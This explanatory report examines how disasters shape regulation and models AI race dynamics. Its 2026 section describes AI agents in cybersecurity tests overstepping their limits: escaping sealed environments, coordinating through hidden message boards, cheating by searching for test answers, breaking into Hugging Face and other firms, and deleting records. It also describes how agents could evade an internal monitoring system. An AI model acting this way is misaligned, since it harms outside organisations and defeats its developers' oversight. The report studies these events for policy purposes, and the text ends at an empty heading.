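Thalidomide is the clearest case of a disaster rescuing a stalled bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the American drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was in serious trouble. In July the Washington Post reported how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies around the world, but fewer than 20 in the United States. Congress passed a revised bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it that October.

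The law had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide was unsafe, and American law already required companies to show that a drug was safe. The main new rule was that they also had to prove it worked, in properly controlled trials. Drug regulators in many other countries later adopted the same standard. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year by more than half, and he argued that it left patients worse off overall. Others replied that many of the missing drugs would have been useless.

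West Germany, where a company had invented thalidomide and where the drug harmed the most children, did not pass a law requiring similar proof until 1976. The United States suffered least but reformed first, because a senator already had a bill waiting.

The Hindenburg fire came closer to ending a technology, but politics also played a part. Airships could fly on helium, which does not burn, but nearly all the world's supply came from the United States. The Hindenburg's German maker had built another large airship to use helium, but after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the US government refused to sell the gas. The new airship flew on hydrogen instead and never carried paying passengers. The US Navy continued to fly smaller helium airships until 1962.

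Accidents helped to end the driverless car programmes of Uber and Cruise, but not the technology itself. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, although its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off while the computer was driving, and the human supervisor was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the supervisor's inattention and also criticised Uber's poor safety culture, much as the IAEA's advisers had done after Chernobyl.

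After the accident, the share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose to 73% in spring 2018, from 63% in late 2017, according to surveys by the American Automobile Association. But Arizona's governor suspended only Uber's tests, and Waymo started a paid taxi service in the state that December.

Cruise's accident was less clearly its own fault. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, partly because officials said it had not shown them the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. A full account on the first day might have saved the company. Waymo, which operated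 in the same streets, kept its permit.

### When an accident leads to useful rules

These cases suggest that a useful response requires investigators who can find a specific cause and publish it, a suitable remedy that is already available, and officials with the power to apply it to the thing that failed. California could suspend one company's permit, and the Soviet government could order changes to the faulty control rods, without shutting down every similar company or reactor.

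Publishing an honest account of an accident helps, but a government can sometimes act sensibly without doing so. When a British reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report because he feared it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States. His government still set up an independent nuclear inspectorate within three years. Secrecy did more harm after the Leningrad accident of 1975, when it kept information from the people running similar reactors.

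Overreaction is harder to identify, because people disagree about how much a risk is worth reducing. One reasonable test is whether the response is likely to kill more people than it saves. By that test, Germany's closures were probably an overreaction. Governments seem most likely to overreact when the public sees every version of a technology as equally dangerous, when the harm from its replacement is hard to notice, and when rival industries gain from a retreat. Italy had no Soviet-designed reactors when it held its 1987 referendum on nuclear power, and few Italians would have connected a death from air pollution with that vote.

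Accidents tend to change nothing when the public never hears about them, when the danger is familiar, or when the victims have no organised group to speak for them. Even a well-known disaster can change nothing if nobody has a proposal ready before public attention fades. Makarin and colleagues found that newspapers covered Chernobyl heavily for only a few weeks, but the accident affected votes in Congress for more than a decade.

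*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the American case to advise people who want AI regulation. It suggests that they form alliances with other groups that want regulation, make use of public suspicion of large technology companies, and work out in advance which policies would reduce the risk. The author warns that a single case is weak evidence. But the Oil Pollution Act and the American drug law of 1962 also support preparing policies in advance, since in both cases the bill came before the disaster.

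Investigators could probably trace an AI accident to a particular company's agent, but officials may have no permit to suspend. California was able to stop Cruise and leave Waymo on the road because both companies needed a permit to operate. The United States does not license frontier models, so after a disaster the government would have to rely on the developer's cooperation, interpret an existing power broadly, or write a new law while the public was still frightened.

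## Whether a disaster would slow competing developers

AI developers would be competing when a disaster happened, and each might fear losing to a rival more than it feared the next accident. Drug makers and electricity companies competed too, but they did not expect to lose everything if they came second. David Tan, a finance scholar, thinks this fear is strong enough that a Chernobyl moment would not slow AI down. In his model, making a shared catastrophe worse does not make competitors more restrained. But several other researchers have modelled the same race and concluded that a large enough danger can make restraint serve a developer's own interests.

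### Tan's model

Two players can each deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tan has the United States and China in mind, though the reasoning also applies to companies. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The model has five main quantities:

- V, the value of the AI if it is safe
- I, the investment the leader must make to deploy it
- D, the cost of a catastrophe to each player
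- π, the chance that the AI is safe
- S, the follower's share of V

The leader pays I and keeps the rest of V if the AI is safe. The follower pays nothing and gets its share. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. On average they can expect:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player races if leading is worth more than following. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. D has disappeared because it was the same in both lines. Setting the difference to zero gives the value of AI above which players race:

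V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

A player that stays out of the race still suffers if its rival's AI causes a catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe gives it no reason to stay out. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

A player with no rival would ask a different question, which is whether deploying the AI is better than doing nothing. It breaks even when the leader's payoff is zero:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

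D stays in this formula. Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0:

| Cost of a catastrophe (D) | Racing threshold (V_P) | Break-even threshold (V_S) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players race even though they expect to end up worse off. If the AI is worth 20 and D is 100, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead. If D is 1,000, they expect to lose 194 and 200, and leading is still better by 6.

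Tan argues that nuclear deterrence is different because a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive. Following is then worth about zero, and the threshold for attacking equals V_S, which rises with the damage a war would do. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he wrote that racing countries treat the risk of extinction as a "cost of doing business".

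### When each side thinks it is safer

AI company heads sometimes say they must stay at the front because their rivals would be less careful. Tan gives Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples. With this belief D no longer cancels, because the player thinks a catastrophe is more likely if its rival leads. If the winner takes everything, the racing threshold becomes:

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

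Suppose a player puts its own chance of building a safe AI at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. When D is 50, its threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. When D is 100, the threshold falls to zero, so the player would deploy an AI with no economic value just to stop its rival from going first. The people most afraid of a catastrophe therefore have the most reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their competitors. Both players speed up if each thinks it is the safer one, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

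### What a warning shot would change

Tan concludes that a warning shot, such as a market crash started by a trading program, would by itself have little effect on the race. It might persuade both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that only raises D. If each thought itself safer than the other, they would race harder. He expects a warning shot to help only if it leads governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

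But a disaster could also change how safe the players think their AI is. Tan does not work through this case, although his formulas give the answer. The figures below keep I at 10 and S at 0, with D at 50 except in the second row:

| What a player believes | Its own π | Its rival's π | Racing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| A catastrophe would cost ten times as much | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
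| Everyone's AI is less safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25 |
| Only the rival's AI is less safe | 0.8 | 0.4 | Below zero |
| Only its own AI is less safe | 0.4 | 0.8 | 75 |

The same disaster could slow the race or speed it up, depending on what people blame. Every developer would have a reason to wait if investigators found a weakness common to all frontier models, but if they blamed one careless company, its rivals might feel more justified in continuing. After Chernobyl, Western nuclear companies pointed out that their reactors had a different design, and an American developer could make a similar argument after a Chinese accident. Amodei was arguing against that reaction when he told every frontier company to treat OpenAI's breach as its own.

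Even doubling the threshold may make no difference. If AI is worth 100 times what it costs to deploy, π would have to fall below 1% before players stopped racing. Company heads expect AI to be enormously valuable, so losing confidence in its safety might not stop them.

### How much the winner takes

Tan sets S close to zero because he expects the first AGI to give its owner economic and military dominance. The result depends heavily on this assumption. In the example, the racing threshold is 12.5 if the follower gets nothing, about 21 if it gets 20%, and 62.5 if it gets 40%. If the two share equally, no value of AI is high enough to make them race.

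So far, coming second in AI has still been valuable. Several companies sell competing frontier models, and freely downloadable models are only months behind. *Against racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. But the past is weak evidence here, because a lead of a few months could become permanent if AI became able to improve itself quickly. Whether governments race depends on what they believe, so a government that expected the winner to take everything would race even if it was mistaken.

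Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the winner's advantage as something that can vary. They consider two countries that can either race towards superintelligence or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of it. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formula gives these results:

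| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both race, or both pause |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause |

If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, a mutual pause becomes stable when the harm from losing control is only about 0.8 times the benefit of a safe win. A disaster that made governments more afraid of losing control could therefore make a pause possible, which contradicts Tan's conclusion.

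### Why other models leave room for restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives the simplest explanation for the disagreement. In its model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a careful pace or to accelerate. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. If either country accelerates, the extra danger reduces both payoffs by c.

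Against a careful rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings the cost c. Careful development by both is therefore stable if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

For example, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. A country then gains 16 by accelerating against a careful rival. If c is 10, both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other doesn't.

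If the rival is already accelerating, however, both countries incur c whether or not the other country joins the race. c therefore cancels, just as D does in Tan's model, and joining is better by 16. In both models, a country does better by racing if its rival is racing. The models differ because Tan starts with the race under way and compares only leading with following, while Abraham and colleagues also allow for both countries holding back.

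Adding that possibility to Tan's example changes the result. With V at 20 and D at 100, the leader loses 14 and the follower 20, but if neither deploys, neither loses anything. Neither country would break a pause if it trusted the other to keep it. That trust might not last if both expected AI to become more valuable. Once V passed 37.5, each country would do better by deploying even if its rival was willing to wait, so each would want to deploy just before the other did. With D at 1,000, that point would not come until V reached 262.5. This calculation is not in either study, but it suggests that a more damaging catastrophe could help after all, by allowing a pause to last longer.

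*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the AI race becomes a stag hunt once the competitors think a catastrophe is likely enough. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can settle for a rabbit if he doubts the other. If the competitors consider a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance. A disaster that raised their estimate from 5% to 15% would then make a mutual pause stable, but each side would still need to be sure that the other was keeping to it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and likewise finds that adding a risk that builds up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

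### Slowing down while a rival catches up

Real developers can change speed as they go, instead of choosing once between racing and pausing. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), published less than two weeks after Amodei's pacing proposal. In their model of two companies, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the best AI system is ahead of that research. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

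In the model, two companies race if the risk is low and keep to the pace of safety research if it is high. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. The model assumes that the companies care only about profit, so they slow down without any concern for the public.

Restraint is easier in this model than in Tan's because a company that is behind cannot cause a disaster straight away. If the leader keeps to the pace of safety research, both companies are safe until the rival catches up. But in one example from the middle range, a leader whose rival always races would earn about 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival caught up than by continuing to race, and that is enough to keep it racing. If the leader expected its rival to slow down too, it would do better by slowing down.

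Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company could promise to slow down, then build a lead before anyone noticed. The longer the delay before release, the more the company gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think that evaluators working inside companies could help sustain a slowdown. A disaster might make companies and governments more willing to let such evaluators in, even if it did not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

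Openness is also risky. Tan warns that if a country saw that its rival was about to build AGI, it might deploy an unsafe AI in desperation. Inspection would work best while both countries were still far from AGI.

### Making the leader pay

A government could also change the race by making the leader pay a penalty that the follower does not. Because the penalty appears in only one player's payoff, it does not cancel. If M is the amount the leader pays when its AI proves unsafe, Tan's racing threshold becomes:

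V_P = (I + (1 − π)M) / ((1 − 2S)π)

In the example where D is 100, a penalty of 50 doubles the threshold to 25. A penalty of 100 raises it to 37.5, which is where a leader facing no penalty would break even. Tan recommends a penalty of 200, twice D, because a catastrophe would hurt the follower as much as the leader. That raises the threshold to 62.5, the point at which deploying the AI benefits the two players together. Since a real catastrophe would also hurt many other countries, the right penalty would be even higher.

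An ordinary lawsuit could not collect that much. Tan therefore wants the leader, before it deploys its AI, to hand over the money to an independent custodian or put it up through a catastrophe bond, a security whose buyers lose money if a specified event occurs. The leader would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. He admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, so the idea suits survivable disasters better.

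The deposit could be much smaller than his formula suggests. The formula applies the penalty only if the AI is unsafe, which in the example happens one time in five. But a company without a certificate would always lose its deposit, and a certain loss of 40 deters it as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 200.

The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, requires owners of large ships to show that they could pay for a spill before the ships may use American ports. Lawmakers could require the same of AI developers after a disaster, when the companies would find it hard to argue that such a disaster could never happen.

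One experiment gives some reason to doubt that larger penalties would deter people who are already racing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people compete in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

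Players in the 90% group made unsafe choices about as often as those in the 60% group. Players responded more to their opponents, taking more risks after the other player had and when they were falling behind. The researchers had not planned the analysis of opponents in advance, and a game for small rewards is a rough guide to how company heads behave. The risk was also private, so the experiment does not test Tan's claim about shared catastrophes. Still, it suggests that after a disaster, a developer may pay more attention to whether its rivals slow down than to the size of a fine.

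Liability also works only if an authority can collect payment. The American government could require deposits from OpenAI and Google, but no court could make the United States or China pay the other for deploying an unsafe AI.

### Sharing the prize

The other remedy is to make losing less costly by promising the follower part of the winner's gains. Tan calculates the share at which a player would deploy only if doing so benefited both:

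S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, this is 40% if D is 100 and about 49% if D is 1,000. One way to arrange it is a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under such a clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to an earlier model of the race. In that model, a company that cuts back on safety is more likely to win and pushes its competitors to cut back too.

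Tan thinks liability must be combined with prize-sharing, because a country that expected to dominate the world might accept almost any penalty. But such a country might also break its promise to share. If AGI gave its owner that much power, nobody could force the winner to hand over 40% of the benefits. The promise would be easiest to enforce if the winner's advantage were modest, but then countries would have less reason to race.

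Rivals can avoid part of this problem by giving each other a stake in their success before anyone has won. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it would gain something if Anthropic came first. The United States and China have no comparable stake in each other's AI companies. They could create one by giving each other access to useful AI systems as they developed them, but each would worry about strengthening a military rival.

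A disaster might make an agreement to share the benefits of AGI more attractive, but it would still require major concessions, mostly from whichever country expected to win the race to build it. The nuclear conventions that followed Chernobyl did not require such large concessions.

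## How governments, companies and the public responded to the AI incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 are a partial test of whether a warning makes developers and governments more careful. Between January and July, AI agents that several developers were testing broke into the computers of outside organisations, and most of the cases became public between July and September. The break-ins injured nobody, so they provide little evidence of how a country would react to a disaster. They are more relevant to an older disagreement between Soares, who expected warnings to change little, and Grace, who expected their effects to accumulate.

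So far the results are mixed. Developers tightened their testing within weeks and let outsiders look more closely at their work. Governments mostly asked questions, and developers kept releasing stronger models.

### What the agents did

The most serious case occurred in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The company had left out some of the safeguards that its products have and cut the test computers off from the internet, but the agents got online anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they left messages for one another, divided up the work and searched other organisations' systems for the answers to the test. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

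The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's network and could read 956 stored secrets, including login details for its security monitoring. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

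None of this would have raised the agents' scores. Most had already got the answer by cheating. They had read online that the test would also check how they found it, but OpenAI's version did not. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the breach, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the intrusion as "clearly unethical".

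Other developers had cases of their own:

| Made public | Models | What they got into | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, OpenAI's own network and accounts on other services | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its models |
| 30 July and 9 September | Anthropic | Outside organisations' systems, in four separate incidents | Anthropic searched its old test records |
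| 4 August | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in British government tests | Nothing, as far as the testers know | The testers noticed unusual data transfers |
| 5 August | Meta | One company, which Meta did not name | Meta disclosed it |
| September | Google | Protected systems, in three cases | A newspaper asked |

OpenAI also reported some smaller escapes. The day before it admitted the Hugging Face breach, it said that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more in August, including one in which a model broke into a real website.

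Anthropic's models did less damage than OpenAI's, but some of it was serious. One mistook a real company for the fictional target of its test, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour, then used login details from one of those systems, which belonged to a security company, to reach the company's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Meta's case also involved a configuration error by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

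The British case was a near miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 test runs. AISI stopped the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts had failed and did no known harm, according to the technical paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). The Hugging Face breach did real harm and exposed a larger danger, which makes it a warning shot, the term OpenAI itself used.

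All these agents had been told to attack something in a test, usually with safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems in the same test when given ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of what a customer using a chatbot might encounter, but much better evidence of the danger inside AI companies before a product is released.

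### How the cases became public

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but did not say whose system it was. OpenAI connected the breach to its own tests on 20 July and said so the next day.

That admission prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and within two days it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. At first it could reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model in that incident stopped only when it reached the test's limit on text.

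Google knew of its three cases in July but disclosed them only in September, when The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Willison (2026). Google said this was because its model had done no harm and had stopped each attack once it identified the target as a real company. That is a fair reason not to alarm people, but airlines report even harmless incidents to one another to help prevent harmful ones.

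The incidents were unlikely to be a publicity stunt, because the victim announced the largest breach before OpenAI did, a government institute reported its own failure, and Google kept quiet. Some commentators did suspect a stunt to show how powerful the models were, though, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. By luck, the agents chose a victim able to detect them. If they had broken into one of the organisations that noticed nothing, the public might still not know about any of these cases.

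OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and others getting online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the tool they were using to communicate. Security staff rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know what the other team had seen in May. Before the Three Mile Island accident, a warning within the nuclear industry had similarly failed to reach the people who needed it.

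Anthropic also changed its explanation of its incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that view on 9 September, after its researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger hints that its targets were real. The model became more likely to say that it might do harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

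Anthropic took six weeks to make a correction similar to the one the IAEA's advisers made six years after Chernobyl. Both corrections moved the blame from how people had used the technology to the technology itself.

### The American order that came first

On 12 June, more than a month before the public heard of any of these incidents, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The binding order was the strongest government action against an AI company in 2026, but it was not a response to the incidents. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody.

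The US government was worried about misuse and believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It suspended access as directed, but warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry.

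Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order's use of export-control law unprecedented. The Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring such remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department may not have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn the order. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

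On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the order completely. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give the government early access to new models so that officials could test them.

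The White House order restricted who could use two finished Anthropic models but left the company free to train new ones. It therefore fell short of the "pause" that safety campaigners had long wanted, although *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested it might have brought one about. The order also did not address the danger that would soon become public. By 12 June, Anthropic's models had already broken into outside systems at least twice, and OpenAI's agents had been getting online without permission for more than two weeks.

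The episode shows that American officials can take a frontier model off the market in an afternoon, unless a court stops them. A government that wanted to act after an AI disaster would probably try the same law.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for the models it was preparing to release. Training had caused some of the trouble by rewarding models for solutions they reached by cheating. The company also moved staff to security and safety, delayed its next major model, Astra, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run.

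Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious record, and later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules requiring outside testers to check that a test is sealed off from the internet and that the task has a solution. Testers must also tell the model what it is not allowed to do, instead of only what it supposedly cannot do.

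Not all of this was a reaction to the incidents. In April, Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic was already struggling to supervise its models, so it would probably have tightened its rules in 2026 anyway, though perhaps not so quickly.

In the models of technology races, a disaster slows everyone only if it makes everyone's AI look less safe. At first Anthropic emphasised how its case differed from OpenAI's. In a July post, it praised OpenAI's transparency but pointed out that OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed environment, while Claude's environment had been left open. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and Meta and Google had had similar cases, which made it much harder to blame one careless company.

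The most lasting change may be that companies now let outsiders examine their systems. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the July breach for OpenAI and published their own report. They then spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported in October that an agent could avoid the system in several ways, and that it did not yet cover all of the company's reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

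On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove a narrow range of information, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI may remove confidential details and ask for delays.

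These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. In early September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Britain's AI Security Institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to test before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Companies can also abandon their own commitments. Anthropic had pledged to stop developing models if it could not control their risks, but later removed the pledge from its charter, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

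### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on the social media site X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety, and wrote that some people building AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

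Researchers had left both companies over safety before, but this time people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

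Four days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic had already supported coordinated pacing on 31 August, and some of its leaders had signed a letter asking for it, so the resignation alone doesn't explain his call. Pressure from staff, the July breach and the models' growing abilities all increased support for a slowdown that month. Nobody can separate their effects, and the breach might have prompted a much smaller response if AI had been improving slowly.

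Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look responsible but also to avoid falling behind.

### What governments did after July

Most of the official responses so far have not required any company to change how it develops AI:

| Date | Response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | A US senator writes to Meta | No |
| About 24 August | Alabama's attorney general sends OpenAI a subpoena | Yes, but only to provide evidence |
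| 29 September | Six companies accept commitments at the White House | No |
| By mid-October | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | No change required so far |
| 12 November | Public Citizen and other nonprofits sue five developers | Only if a court rules for them |
| 4 December | News that the Commission plans formal investigations | Not yet, but they could lead to fines |

The letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) expressed "serious concern" about how Meta contains its models and who may lower their safeguards during tests. The Alabama subpoena carries more weight because OpenAI must respond to it. Attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its documents, which is usually a sign that they are considering their own investigations.

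The White House did not use its June powers again. In September, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears about AI, and companies accepted voluntary commitments at the end of the month. At the end of November, Amodei was still describing the federal law he wanted Congress to pass. The administration had acted within hours when it thought foreigners might misuse an American model, but it responded with far less urgency when American models attacked computers on their own.

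California's reporting law was already in force, but it counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if that causes death or injury, so the July breach did not qualify on that ground. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Legislators had prepared in advance, as the history of oil spills and drug laws suggests they should, but they were thinking mainly of worse events than those that happened first.

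Since 2 August, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month.

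Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the Act. The argument is strongest for the OpenAI model that did most of the damage, because the company never meant to release it. If the lawyers are right, the EU could not regulate a model until it went on sale in Europe, even if it attacked European computers during tests in California.

The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit have asked a San Francisco court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The court would have to read a consumer law very broadly to grant the request. Even if the case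 fails, it may make company leaders more careful about what they admit, which would deprive the public of one of its better sources of warning.

### Public opinion

For several years, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slow AI development. The table shows these surveys alongside the Rasmussen poll on the outages of November 2026.

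| Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, December 2022 | 11,004 US adults | 38% more concerned than excited |
| Pew, July–August 2023 | 11,201 US adults | 52% more concerned than excited |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | 50% more concerned than excited |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | 80% wanted to keep the rules, even if AI develops more slowly |
| Rasmussen, November 2026 | 1,050 likely US voters | 46% thought the recent technology problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack |

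The last poll can't show whether the summer's incidents made people more afraid of AI, because it covered the outages and not AI. Repeating Pew's question would be the right test. A sample of about 5,000 people has a margin of error of roughly one and a half percentage points, so even a modest change would be detectable.

In earlier polls, concern about AI rose by 14 points in about eight months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, without any accident. Public opinion can evidently move quickly when people see for themselves what AI can do. And if four in five Americans already wanted safety rules in 2025, public opposition does not explain why Congress failed to pass them.

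However, the Gallup question was easy to agree with because it combined safety with data security and didn't mention anything respondents might have to give up. People can support a rule in a survey without considering it when they vote. A disaster might make many more people insist on AI rules even if it changed few minds about whether they are needed. Coxon's huge audience shows that the subject could hold the public's attention for a day or two, but not how many readers agreed with the post.

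### Whether AI development slowed

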